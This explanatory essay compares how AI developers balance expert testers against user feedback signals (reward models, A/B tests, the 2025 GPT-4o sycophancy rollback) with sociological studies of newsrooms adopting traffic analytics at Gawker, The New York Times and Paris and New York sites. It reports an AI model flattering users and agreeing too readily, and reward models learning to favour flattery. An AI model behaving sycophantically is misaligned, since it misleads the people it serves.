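# Balancing developer judgment against user feedback in shaping AI behavior

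## How developers set an assistant's behavior, and what user signals are

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained to respond in particular ways. Developers decide how an assistant should behave by using their own judgment and user signals. Staff decide what a model should do, write much of it down in a specification (a statement of intended behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution), and try out new versions by hand before release. User signals are any data on how people react to a model, from ratings to how often they come back. The two sources often agree, but sometimes users in a trial prefer a new version that experienced testers say has something wrong with it, and the developer must decide whether to release it.

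OpenAI faced that choice in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It released the update, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests before launch generally looked good and users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, estimates that a review like OpenAI's involves hundreds of signals and admits that relying on qualitative judgment "feels risky".

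### From raw text to an assistant

An assistant begins as a pre-trained model, which has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces the name George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, produces Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

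The first of those later stages is fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trains the pre-trained model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This stage only requires someone to tell better answers from worse ones, which is usually much easier than writing ideal answers.

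The scores come from several reward signals. OpenAI's list includes whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful, whether it fits the Model Spec, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and the weights matter as much as the list. OpenAI has not published its weights, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a set from Meta. The researchers trained three versions of a chat model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. A third reward, for the likelihood that a user would tap a heart on the answer, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Users supplied the hearts, but the research team chose how much they counted, as developers do whenever they train a model on users' reactions.

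### Reward models

People cannot rate every answer a model writes during training. Han and colleagues trained for about 10,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and four candidate answers per prompt, or roughly five million answers. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer, and use its predictions to score the answers.

The standard design, which Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets out in full, uses the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one of which a person preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the scores imply a probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

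P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible; formally, it minimizes the average of −log P(preferred over rejected). Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A high score therefore means that people would probably pick the answer over the alternatives, but the answer may still be bad. As Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, both answers in a pair can be wrong, with the preferred one merely less so.

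When developers have no pairs of responses to compare, they use a simpler design. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million of the assistant's responses, 100,000 of which had received a heart from users, to estimate the probability that a new response would receive one.

Either way, the reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer cares about. It estimates which answers people would pick, and those picks are themselves a proxy for quality. If many raters share a taste, the score reflects it whether or not the developer wants it to. Lambert lists long answers, certain formatting habits and sycophancy as examples, and considers the first two easier to detect and correct.

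### Kinds of user signal

People can state their reaction, or the developer can infer it from their behavior. The reaction can come immediately or much later, and from a paid rater or an ordinary user. Here is how some common signals compare on these three points.

| Signal | Stated or inferred | When it arrives | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers in a labeling task | Stated | At once | Paid rater |
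| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart | Stated | At once | User |
| Accepting a code suggestion | Inferred | At once | User |
| Sending another message within ten minutes | Inferred | Within minutes | User |
| Keeping the model's edit in a program | Inferred | Later | User |
| Still using the assistant in the second week | Inferred | After days | User |

Few users give explicit feedback. In Han and colleagues' data, users pressed the heart on about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. (Han and colleagues call the heart implicit feedback, although the user has to press it.) Signals from users' behavior are far more common. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) ran sentiment analysis on the prompts that 372 professional programmers typed to an assistant. They detected satisfaction or annoyance in about 8% of interactions, more than 13 times the rate of explicit feedback.

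Plentiful user feedback can still be poor training data. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two collections of chat logs for implicit feedback, such as requests for clarification, and tried to improve models with it. The content of that feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Signals inferred from behavior also need interpreting. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports that a new version of its autocomplete model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. Programmers may well prefer getting the same help with fewer interruptions, but the acceptance rate would look just as good if the model had stopped attempting anything difficult.

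Delayed signals are closer to what a developer wants but harder to train on, because no single answer accounts for a person's return. Han and colleagues looked for an immediate signal that correlates with retention, the share of users who come back. When the ratio of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active between days 8 and 14 were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent on the first day, but this is still a correlation, since people who like the product may both give hearts and return. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the failed update to too much focus on short-term feedback.

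Paid raters, unlike users, follow instructions the developer wrote, so their choices already contain some developer judgment. Han and colleagues see this as a drawback, since raters who follow guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta project, a set of AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. That team instead made raters' choices the main reward because it could control the quality of that data, while user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

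Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a reward model trained on thumbs would learn to score flattery highly. Users also skipped the button when the model asked a clarifying question and pressed it on the final answer, so the reward model learned to score long answers above clarifying questions. Much of this bias comes from when users press the button, and would arise even if they judged answers very well.

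### Where a signal can act

Developers can use user signals as rewards during training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. The company collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, retrains the model, runs automated tests and releases the result. It does this as often as every five hours, which leaves little time for anyone to try each version by hand. In a trial, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

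Developers can instead use the same signal to decide whether to release a new version. In an A/B test, the developer gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Nie and colleagues typically gave the new version to a tenth of their traffic and the current one to another tenth, for a week. They compared breadth (the share of days on which the average user engaged at all) and depth (how much people engaged, among those who did). Seven of the eight versions they released after launch improved on the version before, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Paid raters had supplied the main training reward for these models, but they ranked answers by how engaging they were, and user engagement was the project's declared goal. A developer that keeps users' reactions out of the main reward can still let them shape the model by using them to choose which versions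 to release.

A/B tests can detect small changes. Han and colleagues exposed each version to at least a million prompts. With the strongest weight on hearts, the share of answers receiving one rose from 0.1% to 0.128%, a reported gain of 28%. Their calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user sends many, so the real uncertainty is wider than the published figure. The 28% gain would probably remain significant after a correction, but the 9.7% gain from the milder weight, which only just reached statistical significance, might not. Even a large test covers only what its designers thought to measure. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests on GPT-4o lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

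Users' reactions can also lead a developer to revise the specification. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), public feedback and problems that staff notice in testing regularly lead to changes in the text. For one revision, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behavior and proposed rules. This route is slow because a person has to read the complaint and decide whether the rule was wrong or the model broke it, but unlike a thumbs-down, it lets users give reasons.

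### What developer judgment consists of

Anyone on OpenAI's staff can propose a change to the Model Spec, and dozens of people have written parts of it. A group drawn from departments across the company approves the final text. A smaller group of experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well tests each candidate model at length and reports whether it seems helpful, respectful and consistent with the document. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and acknowledges that taste plays a part in them. The company then decides whether to launch the model, but it does not name the people who made that decision about GPT-4o.

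Developers also shape behavior through less visible decisions, such as how much weight to give each reward, what to tell raters, and what to record in an A/B test. A developer can write a rule and still train a model that doesn't always follow it. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### Choice, endorsement and benefit

People who argue about user feedback often conflate what users choose, what they would endorse on reflection, and what benefits them. A user might give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises their business plan, then wish a year later, after losing their savings, that the assistant had pointed out the plan's flaw. That user chose the praise but does not endorse the choice on reflection. A reply can also harm someone who chose it and would still endorse it. For example, a patient who receives false reassurance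 about a symptom may always be grateful for it and still be worse off.

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behavior, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes the weaknesses of each. People may not report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can sway them. Behavior poses a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that observation alone cannot establish both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it. A thumbs-up on a flattering reply is equally consistent with a user who wants praise and chose well and one who wants candor and chose badly. More clicks of the same kind won't separate the two, so whoever interprets the clicks has to assume something about what people want.

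Asking people directly does not remove the problem. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as their main reason for wanting an AI's help with writing, but urgency had almost no relation to their choices. The effort a task demanded had the strongest relation, with a correlation of about 0.6. People gave the two similar average ranks (2.06 for urgency, 2.18 for effort), so their mistake was mainly in underestimating how much more closely effort was related to their choices.

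*Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person, judging by the preferences they hold at the end of a period, still supports how events went. The answer depends on when the person is asked. Another problem arises if the assistant helped form those later preferences, since someone it talked into something may sincerely endorse the result.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) concludes that if people's deep values differ from both their words and their actions, developers who want to serve those values must impose constraints that they did not learn from user input. This gives developers a legitimate reason to use their own judgment. It also gives them an excuse, because a company can claim that a change is good for users who plainly dislike it, and user ratings cannot disprove the claim.

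Journalists faced a version of this problem earlier. They had professional standards for what counted as news, and for a long time they knew only roughly what their readers read. Then web software began to show them which stories people clicked, minute by minute, and sociologists in some of those newsrooms recorded how editors and reporters responded to the numbers. One clear limit of the comparison is that an editor can look at a traffic figure and ignore it, whereas a reward signal changes a model without anyone having to look at it.

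## What fieldworkers saw when traffic data entered newsrooms

Journalists had data about their audiences long before the web, and mostly ignored it. In the 1960s and 1970s the sociologist Herbert Gans studied the newsrooms of the American television networks CBS and NBC and the newsmagazines *Time* and *Newsweek*. *Deciding What's News* (Gans, 1979) reports that the journalists there knew little about their audience, rejected feedback from it, and wrote and filmed for their superiors and for themselves. Gans had assumed that, because they worked for commercial companies, they would think about their audience when they chose stories.

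Journalists received plenty of feedback. *Time* alone got about 60,000 letters in 1977. They read letters that pointed out factual mistakes and noticed when an unusual number arrived, but they dismissed most of the rest as unrepresentative, with some reason. Gans read a month of letters about NBC's evening news and found 18% of them partly or wholly incomprehensible. Six of the people who wrote those letters had sent 14% of all the mail. Of the letters with a recognizable political position, only 7% were clearly liberal or populist. The few users who press a thumbs-up button today are also a self-selected group.

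Journalists had a weaker case against audience research, because it does not depend on who chooses to write in. Some objected that a survey could not help them choose between individual stories. One editor knew from research that his most popular cover was a pretty girl on a red background, but he could not run it every week. Journalists also resisted any evidence that cast doubt on their news judgment. When NBC's researchers showed a sample of viewers a set of news films, the viewers liked films that the journalists thought poor and disliked the "good stories". The journalists were too appalled to notice, as Gans did, that the viewers had judged the films by topic, preferring subjects that touched their own lives, while they themselves had judged them by quality.

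The journalists relied on their own reactions instead of data. They told Gans that if a story bored them, it would bore the audience. Some tried stories out on their wives, neighbors and secretaries. Almost all the television journalists he interviewed pictured their viewers as basically middle-class. Only one knew that the audience was mainly working-class, and he came from a blue-collar home. The newsrooms also had many conventions about what viewers liked, such as the belief that they preferred film to a presenter reading the news, but nobody had systematically tested them. So the journalists' judgment contained a good deal of guesswork about the audience, some of it wrong, and they had little reason to check it. Executives and top editors could lose their posts when ratings or circulation fell, but those figures covered a whole program or magazine and didn't show how audiences had received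 any single reporter's story.

*The Audience in the Mind's Eye* (2019), a report from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reviews studies from the print era and finds that newspaper reporters pictured their readers as colleagues, sources, friends and family. The historian Robert Darnton, who worked at *The New York Times* in the 1960s, recalled that reporters wrote for one another as well as for the public. However, some correspondents in a 1973 study spoke with pride of an article that had brought in 300 letters.

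### How the fieldworkers worked

Web analytics gave newsrooms a traffic count for every story, updated by the second. The sociologists Caitlin Petre and Angèle Christin spent the first half of the 2010s studying what journalists did with these counts.

In *The Traffic Factories*, Petre (2015) studied Chartbeat, a company that sold traffic data, and two of its customers, Gawker Media and *The New York Times*. At Chartbeat, she sat in on meetings and client training from August 2013 to January 2014 and held 22 interviews with 16 employees. At Gawker Media, a network of blogs known for its devotion to traffic, she held 30 interviews, read internal memos, attended some staff meetings and spent five days watching the group chats of two sites. At the *Times*, she held 23 interviews with 20 people between 2011 and 2015 but did not observe the newsroom. Chartbeat gave her access on condition that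 it could review quotations and anecdotes from its offices. It removed two of the 29 she submitted and trimmed three, but did not see her analysis in advance.

Christin compared web newsrooms in New York and Paris. In an article for LSE (2015), she describes shadowing journalists and editors, listening to their remarks about traffic, following their exchanges on Twitter and interviewing them repeatedly. By the time she wrote *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing* (2014), she had spent more than 400 hours in the editorial departments of six publications and conducted about a hundred interviews. Her book, *Metrics at Work* (2020), draws on four years of fieldwork and concentrates on two news sites, which she gave the pseudonyms The Notebook (New York) and LaPlace (Paris).

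A third researcher, C. W. Anderson, had started earlier. He studied the Philadelphia news media from 2006 to 2012, including six months of newsroom fieldwork in 2009 (Anderson, 2016). He found that the web producers, who ran the news sites, judged news very differently from the journalists Gans had studied, and that managers were deliberately spreading traffic figures through the newsroom. In *Between creative and quantified audiences*, Anderson (2011) argues that talk of an "active" audience that comments and contributes helped create conditions in which reporters had less autonomy and relied on audience metrics to supplement their own judgment.

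Long observation can catch things that a questionnaire would miss. Many writers told Christin that they did not care about page views, yet they almost always checked whether they were on the list of the ten most-read articles. Fieldwork can also trace, step by step, how a number comes to affect a decision, and what people take the number to mean, but it measures the size of an effect poorly. Petre could report that Gawker's writers felt they had less time for long articles, but she could not say how many articles went unwritten because of the traffic targets, since she had no Gawker without targets for comparison. Her account of life at Gawker also rests mainly on what people told her, and nobody openly discussed metrics during her days in the group chats. Both studies describe newsrooms as they were up to about 2015, when Gawker was already changing its rules.

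### A dashboard designed not to offend

Chartbeat's dashboard showed live figures on how many people were on a site, how they had got there and what they were reading. The company had to sell it to a profession that had long rejected such information. NBC's audience researchers had faced the same difficulty. By 1978 they appeared to have won the journalists' trust, partly because they stopped making recommendations and avoided studies meant to cast doubt on news judgment. Chartbeat arrived at a similar policy.

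Its staff deferred to editors in conversation. One told a client, "you already know it intrinsically, but the data confirms it." They also chose the figures with journalists' values in mind. The top left corner of the new dashboard showed engaged time, the average time people spent actively reading or watching, and recirculation, the share of visitors who went on to a second page. Below these, the dashboard divided visitors into new, returning and loyal. Chartbeat promoted these measures as rewarding serious reporting, unlike page views, which had a reputation for encouraging clickbait.

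Chartbeat also chose not to have its dashboard recommend what to write or where to put it on the page, although it could have built such a feature. A competitor, Visual Revenue, did offer such advice. At a conference in 2013, an editor at *The Sun*, a British tabloid, said that when the Catholic Church elected a new pope, Visual Revenue's software recommended moving the story far down the home page and putting one about the singer Katy Perry above it. The editor thought the tool valuable but said that a person had to step in at such moments. Chartbeat's employees told this story so often that Petre came to regard it as company folklore.

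But many of Chartbeat's users paid little attention to the measures it was proudest of. They watched a dial, like a car's speedometer, that showed how many people were on the site at that second, and they called it addictive. Petre asked an employee whether editors had taken to the product because engaged time suited the way they thought. He said he wished he could say yes, but editors worried constantly about whether they were getting enough traffic, and the dial let them check from moment to moment. Even an employee who wrote for the company's own blog, which had three readers at a time, felt a thrill when a fourth arrived.

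Clients could also find the dial flattering. Each paid for a maximum number of simultaneous visitors, and the needle stuck at the top when a site exceeded it. One client told Chartbeat that her team liked to imagine the hidden figure was more than double their limit, a kind of illusion that she said kept them optimistic. Chartbeat employees knew the stuck needle looked like a fault but kept it because it excited people.

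Petre compares engaged time to vegetables and the dial to candy, and points out that Chartbeat faced the same choice as its customers, who had to decide how much serious news and celebrity gossip to publish. AI developers would recognize the problem. Chartbeat's staff believed that engaged time served users better, users preferred the dial, and the company supplied both. It gave its preferred measures the best position on the screen, but users looked past them.

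A newsroom that watched engaged time would not necessarily have produced more serious news either. Chartbeat compared stories about a dress that looked different colors to different people with stories about a federal court's ruling on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The dress stories got far more clicks, and although their lead in reading time was smaller, they still got 2.5 times as much.

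### What Gawker rewarded

Gawker's owner, Nick Denton, had made measurement part of the company's identity. In its early days he paid writers partly by page views, and in 2010 he shifted the emphasis to unique visitors, the number of different people (in practice, browsers or devices) who visit a site in a given period. A screen called the Big Board hung over the reception desk on the editorial floor and ranked the most popular stories across the company's sites, minute by minute. Shortly before Petre arrived, Gawker had added a second display that ranked writers by the unique visitors they had attracted in the past 30 days, with green arrows for those rising and red arrows for those falling.

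Bonuses also depended on unique visitors. Each month, every site had a growth target based on its own recent traffic. A site that beat its target received a bonus of the same percentage of its monthly budget, up to 20%, so beating the target by 12% earned 12% of the budget. The site's editor divided the bonus among the writers. Because targets were based on past traffic, a very good month made the following targets harder to meet. One editor had found the start of every month stressful for two years.

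Gawker also judged writers individually. It expected each writer's salary to come to no more than $20 per thousand unique visitors their posts brought in, so a writer on $5,000 a month needed at least 250,000 unique visitors a month. Writers who stayed above $20 for long risked losing their jobs, and those who wanted a raise had to show that their traffic had grown roughly in proportion.

These rules changed what the numbers on the dashboard meant. In *The Experience of Working at Gawker*, a chapter of her report, Petre explains that staff watched the count of people currently on a page as an early sign that a post would bring in many unique visitors. That count depends on how fast people arrive and how long they stay:

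visitors on the page ≈ arrivals per minute × average minutes each person stays

Chartbeat designed its measures of engaged time and returning readers to reward quality, but at Gawker a high score on either could look like a failure. Six hundred people on a page could mean 600 arrivals a minute staying one minute each, or 200 a minute staying three. The second case suggests a more absorbing article but brings in a third as many unique visitors, so some staff were disappointed when a busy post had a high engaged time. A large share of returning readers could also be unwelcome, because Gawker and its advertisers wanted new people.

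The writers adapted by repeating what had worked. One writer could list the subjects that reliably drew traffic to her site, such as unhinged letters and friendships between animals of different species. When a short post about the upcoming finale of a television series did surprisingly well, an editor ordered another for the morning after the broadcast and said he didn't care what was in it. The writers also posted as often as they could because traffic was hard to predict. One compared each post to a lottery ticket, but admitted that posting more left less time for long, reported articles. Editors said they were glad to have such articles, but when one attracted only 10,000 visitors in a day, they had to make up the missing traffic elsewhere.

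Gans had described networks and magazines going to great lengths to beat rival companies. At Gawker, competition turned inward, because writers could see their sister sites' traffic all day but rarely knew the traffic of rival sites in any detail. A writer at Jezebel, the company's feminist site, badly wanted to overtake Deadspin, its sports site, but was only mildly curious about other women's sites. A writer on video games asked why his site could not grow as fast as the ones about sports and celebrity gossip. Christin similarly told Stanford News in 2018 that clicks let people compare articles they could not compare before, and that this changes the hierarchy among journalists. The common measure made it easy to skip the question of whether a sports site and a feminist site should have the same growth target.

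Despite all this, Gawker's staff insisted they were free. Some had turned down jobs at older media companies that cared far less about traffic, and others had left for such companies and come back. They said Denton let them write whatever they wanted. Petre notes that people who hated the system probably wouldn't have joined or stayed, but she does not think the rest were fooling themselves. Gawker gave writers fewer style instructions and less editorial supervision than a traditional newspaper would. A numerical target can control the outcome while leaving the method open, which may be why it felt like freedom to people who were good at meeting it.

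### Why Gawker found traffic hard to give up

By 2014 Denton wanted something other than traffic. He hoped that writers and readers would work on stories together on Kinja, which required the writers to talk to the readers. Kinja was a publishing system Gawker had built, where readers could discuss articles and write their own posts.

Management first told writers to join the discussion under at least 80% of their posts, and named those who fell short in an email to staff. Writers found that they could comply by just typing "great point!" Management then introduced a bonus for good participation, but it had no way to measure how good a conversation was, and staff doubted that it awarded the money fairly. The new bonus was worth at most 2% of a site's monthly budget, a tenth of the maximum traffic bonus. Talking with commenters also left writers less time for posts that could earn the larger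 bonus. Many employees concluded that traffic was still what mattered, despite what Denton told them.

They also resisted because many of the comments were hostile, and women and people of color on the staff received harassment and threats. Some writers coped by not reading comments at all. Traffic could be a comfort, though. One editor who hated the commenters took screenshots when the number of people on her site passed 9,000, as proof that she was good at her job. What the audience said in comments conflicted with what staff inferred from its visits. A visit didn't reveal what the visitor thought of the article, so a writer could take it as approval.

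In the report's *Key Findings*, Petre describes a deeper obstacle. Gawker staff tended to think that a good post would find a large audience, and their sense of what was good came partly from years of seeing which posts had done so. Their editorial judgment therefore depended partly on metrics, though people usually treat the two as separate and potentially in conflict. When management asked them to care less about traffic, they took it as an attack on their judgment.

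This finding makes it harder to decide how much weight an AI developer should give to each side. A developer that overrules an A/B test because its expert testers object assumes that the testers offer an independent opinion. If those testers have spent years watching which versions won such tests, and the company has rewarded the winners, some of their taste may come from past user signals. Their agreement with a test would then be weaker evidence than it seems, though their disagreement might be more informative because it would go against what they had learned to expect.

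At the end of 2014 Gawker tried a more direct remedy. As Petre recounts in *A Moment of Convergence on Metrics?*, Denton wrote that the company's journalists had become "slaves to the Facebook algorithm" and had gained traffic from viral stories they would rather have mocked. He replaced a traffic chart on the office wall with a selection of the best stories. Tommy Craggs, the new executive editor, and a small group of senior staff known as the Politburo chose the stories and would now also set the bonuses.

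Some editors questioned whether the Politburo could fairly judge subjects it knew little about. Craggs, who had previously edited the sports site, answered that Facebook had in effect decided their bonuses the year before, and asked whether they trusted Facebook more than him. He suspected that some of them did. A traffic count can measure the wrong thing, but it applies the same rule to everyone and people can check it. A committee of senior colleagues has to earn that trust, and so does a small group of testers that can stop a launch.

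Gawker kept the Big Board up and still displayed traffic on every post, ranked its writers online and calculated how many visitors each salary bought. Craggs told Petre that he did not expect traffic to collapse, partly because writers had grown used to pursuing stories that drew it. Petre was cautious about the new promises because Denton had made similar ones in 2012 with little effect. Her fieldwork ended too early to show whether the judgment writers had formed under the old rewards would change under the new ones.

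### New York and Paris

Gawker was an extreme case, and Christin's comparison shows that similar traffic figures could have different effects elsewhere. Her two main newsrooms had similar editorial goals, software and even office furniture. In a 2018 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, she reports that editors at the New York site based significant decisions on traffic, while its staff writers were relatively unconcerned. In Paris, the editors had mixed feelings about traffic, and the writers fixated on it.

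The New York editors often set traffic goals, according to a summary of the article by The Society Pages, a sociology site. Their writers did not let the figures affect how they saw themselves as professionals, and judged quality by their peers' opinions. In Paris, editors sometimes described too much attention to traffic as a threat to journalistic integrity. According to a review of Christin's book in the Sydney Review of Books, the Paris editors used the numbers as a general indicator of readers' interest and felt a duty to publish important stories regardless of traffic. But their writers followed the popularity of their own articles closely, and some said the figures affected their mood at work or their decisions about what to report.

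Christin attributes the contrast to how journalists in each country understood the role of their audience. American journalism had professionalized earlier and more fully, and had long faced commercial pressure. A New York writer could therefore treat traffic as a business matter for editors to handle, and look to other journalists to judge the work. French journalism had less experience of market forces and a stronger tradition of addressing the public as citizens, so a Paris writer could take high traffic as evidence of having reached that public and of mattering in its debates. But French journalists had also been taught to distrust commercial measures, including traffic, so they were both drawn to the numbers and embarrassed by them.

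Møller Hartley (2020), reviewing the book in *MedieKultur*, reports that Christin describes the New York office as bureaucratic, with power attached to fixed roles. The Paris office had a looser hierarchy and a messier way of working. Christin calls the form of power there "disciplinary", the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for controlling people by leading them to monitor themselves. Clear roles may have protected the New York writers, because worrying about traffic was somebody else's job. In Paris, writers worried about the figures even though editors were reluctant to turn them into rules.

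The similarity of the two offices is the strongest part of this evidence. If traffic software had a fixed effect on journalists, two sites with much the same software should have responded similarly. It is less certain that national history explains the difference. With only one site in each country, the influence of France can't be separated from that of LaPlace, and Christin lists many other things that affect how journalists react, including a site's age, finances and management style, and whether its staff began their careers in print. She found conflicted feelings most often at publications with high editorial ambitions and unstable finances. Møller Hartley adds that the book leaves open how far these differences in interpretation produced different journalism, which would have to be measured.

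Petre's cases also limit how much national tradition can explain. Gawker was an American company, and many of its writers were as fixated on traffic as those in Paris. *The New York Times* was in the same city and used the same analytics supplier, but mainly editors could see the figures, and they rarely used them to choose stories. Traffic affected pay and job security at Gawker, while the *Times* did not use online metrics in reporters' yearly evaluations. National tradition may well shape how journalists interpret traffic figures when little depends on them, but journalists whose salaries depend on the figures have a strong reason to watch them in any country.

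Having audience data may change less than either its supporters or its critics expected. For *The Audience in the Mind's Eye*, the Tow Center interviewed New York City reporters who covered local education, years after audience data had become common in newsrooms. The reporters were more open to hearing from readers than journalists in the 1970s had been. But they still based their picture of the reader mainly on people they knew, and they found it hard to tell whether their work was reaching the readers they wanted.

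## How journalists resisted traffic data and how they came to accept it

Gawker hung its traffic figures above the reception desk. At *The New York Times*, editors could open Chartbeat and Google Analytics, but reporters generally could not. According to the Tow Center's *Analytics at The New York Times*, a chapter of Petre's report, access mostly depended on rank, although web producers and a few other junior online staff also had it. The *Times* set no rules for whether editors should look at the figures or how they should use them. "We're not 'American Idol,'" Bill Keller, then the executive editor, said in 2010, explaining that readers came for the paper's judgment rather than the crowd's.

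In the Tow Center's *The Thinking Behind Restricted Access to Metrics*, Petre reports two reasons for the restriction. One was a fear that reporters who saw the figures would abandon important subjects for popular ones. One reporter predicted that this would lead to a lot of stories about the actress Angelina Jolie. But people usually described such a shift as a remote possibility, and Petre often heard that the culture of the *Times* ruled it out.

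She gives more weight to the other reason, that editors expected reporters to misread the figures. One reporter wondered whether the difference between 425,000 hits and 372,000 meant anything. An editor said two stories were rarely comparable, because so many other things affected their traffic. Traffic was also a poor measure of some of the paper's aims, such as bringing about change.

Sometimes "misreading" the data just meant disagreeing with an editor. The list of most-emailed stories was on the public website, and reporters whose stories reached the top would ask for a place on the home page. One editor found these requests annoying and cited them as a reason not to show reporters any more data. Others worried that real readership figures would demoralize reporters, who tended to assume that everyone who bought the paper read their article. Petre concludes that the figures threatened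 the editors' authority as well as their news judgment, because reporters could use them to assess their own work. Restricting the data may have protected the quality of the news, but it also spared editors from having to argue with their staff about what quality meant.

Editors did share figures when it suited them, as Petre recounts in the Tow Center's *The Invocation and Disclosure of Selective Metrics as a Management Tool*. Writing for the website carried less prestige than writing for print. The *Times* gave reporters an etched aluminum sheet to mark their first front-page story, and one editor remarked that nobody wanted a plaque of the home page. So the same editor who disliked hearing about the most-emailed list would tell a reporter that 8,000 people had been reading a story at nine that morning. Another had assigned three reporters to a World Series game, two for print and one for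 Bats, the paper's baseball blog. The blog's reporter was unhappy, so the editor asked an analyst for old traffic figures to show him that his audience would be larger there. "If I need to prove a point, I go there," one editor told Petre. Because these editors looked for figures only after making their decisions, traffic didn't drive the decisions, but the figures could hardly reveal a bad one either.

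Reporters found their own ways to get the data. The Tow Center's *The Black Market for Data* describes one who looked over a web producer's shoulder and talked through the traffic patterns with him. Others used free tools to follow reactions on social media, and a few still had logins from earlier jobs at the paper. The staff who wrote the *Innovation Report*, an internal study of the paper's digital problems, used this to argue for openness. They told the executive editor that many reporters were already getting figures and would be more likely to misinterpret them without full data and some training.

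The technology site The Verge also withheld detailed traffic data from its reporters, but its managing editor, Nilay Patel, says in American Journalism Review's *Why The Verge Declines To Share Detailed Metrics With Reporters* (2014) that access to Chartbeat spread through the office whatever he did. Patel expected the site's traffic to taper off eventually and didn't want its focus to change when it did. One of his reporters, Russell Brandom, said he would spend hours looking at the figures if he could, and compared them to a box of cookies he shouldn't finish. He thought the ban was right but that someone else had to impose it. His support is a strong argument for such a rule because he wanted the data himself.

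Other journalists found the idea insulting. Audrey Cooper, managing editor of the *San Francisco Chronicle*, said that newspapers pay reporters to sift through information, and asked why reporters couldn't sift through information about their own work. Chris Moran of *The Guardian* asked why journalists would rather make usually wrong assumptions about readers than look at the data. The magazine contacted ten other publications and found none with an explicit ban.

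Even at the *Times*, the restriction never covered everything. The Tow Center's *The Subculture of Online-only Sections* reports that traffic weighed heavily in decisions about which blogs to cut and which interactive features to build. Petre takes the restriction as a sign that editors thought the data was seductive, since they would have had little reason to restrict data they considered irrelevant.

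### Headlines but not subjects

Most journalists at the *Times* were willing to make some use of traffic data, but they wanted to separate respectable uses from disreputable ones. Petre (2022) calls these clean and dirty uses in *"Traffic whoring" or simply optimizing?*, an essay adapted from her book. Journalists usually distinguished between form and content, so data could help decide how to package, time and promote a story, but not whether to cover the subject. An editor whom Petre calls Tim explained that stories about East Asia generally went online at 9 p.m. in New York, when they could reach morning readers in Asia and Asian American readers on the West Coast.

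*The Guardian* showed its journalists far more data but described the same limit. Its digital chief, Tanya Cordrey, told Beet.TV (2014) that data determined how the paper amplified its stories but not what it covered. Five years later, its chief data officer, Catherine Brien, gave an example in Contagious' *Donors, data and deadlines*. If an article on a usually popular topic failed to engage readers, an editor might write a better headline or cut the word count, but would not change the journalism. However, cutting the word count means deciding what to leave out, so data would still affect what the article covered.

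People at the *Times* also disagreed about which decisions traffic data should influence. A reporter whom Petre calls Cynthia considered a story's prominence part of its content and did not want popular opinion to decide it, but Tim was happy to use the figures to find stories for the home page.

Petre argues that this distinction can't be maintained, because form and distribution are editorial choices too. She cites research by Kevin Barnhurst and John Nerone on the design of American newspapers. Front pages of the late nineteenth century were cluttered, while those of a century later had more white space and a clear order of importance, which suited a profession that saw itself as helping readers make sense of a chaotic world. People stop noticing that a design is a choice when every newspaper uses it. Distribution affects who reads what, and nearly all news organizations now rely partly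 on social media companies' algorithms to distribute their work. If a newspaper chooses which stories to promote based on traffic, traffic affects what its readers learn, even if reporters chose every subject without looking at the data.

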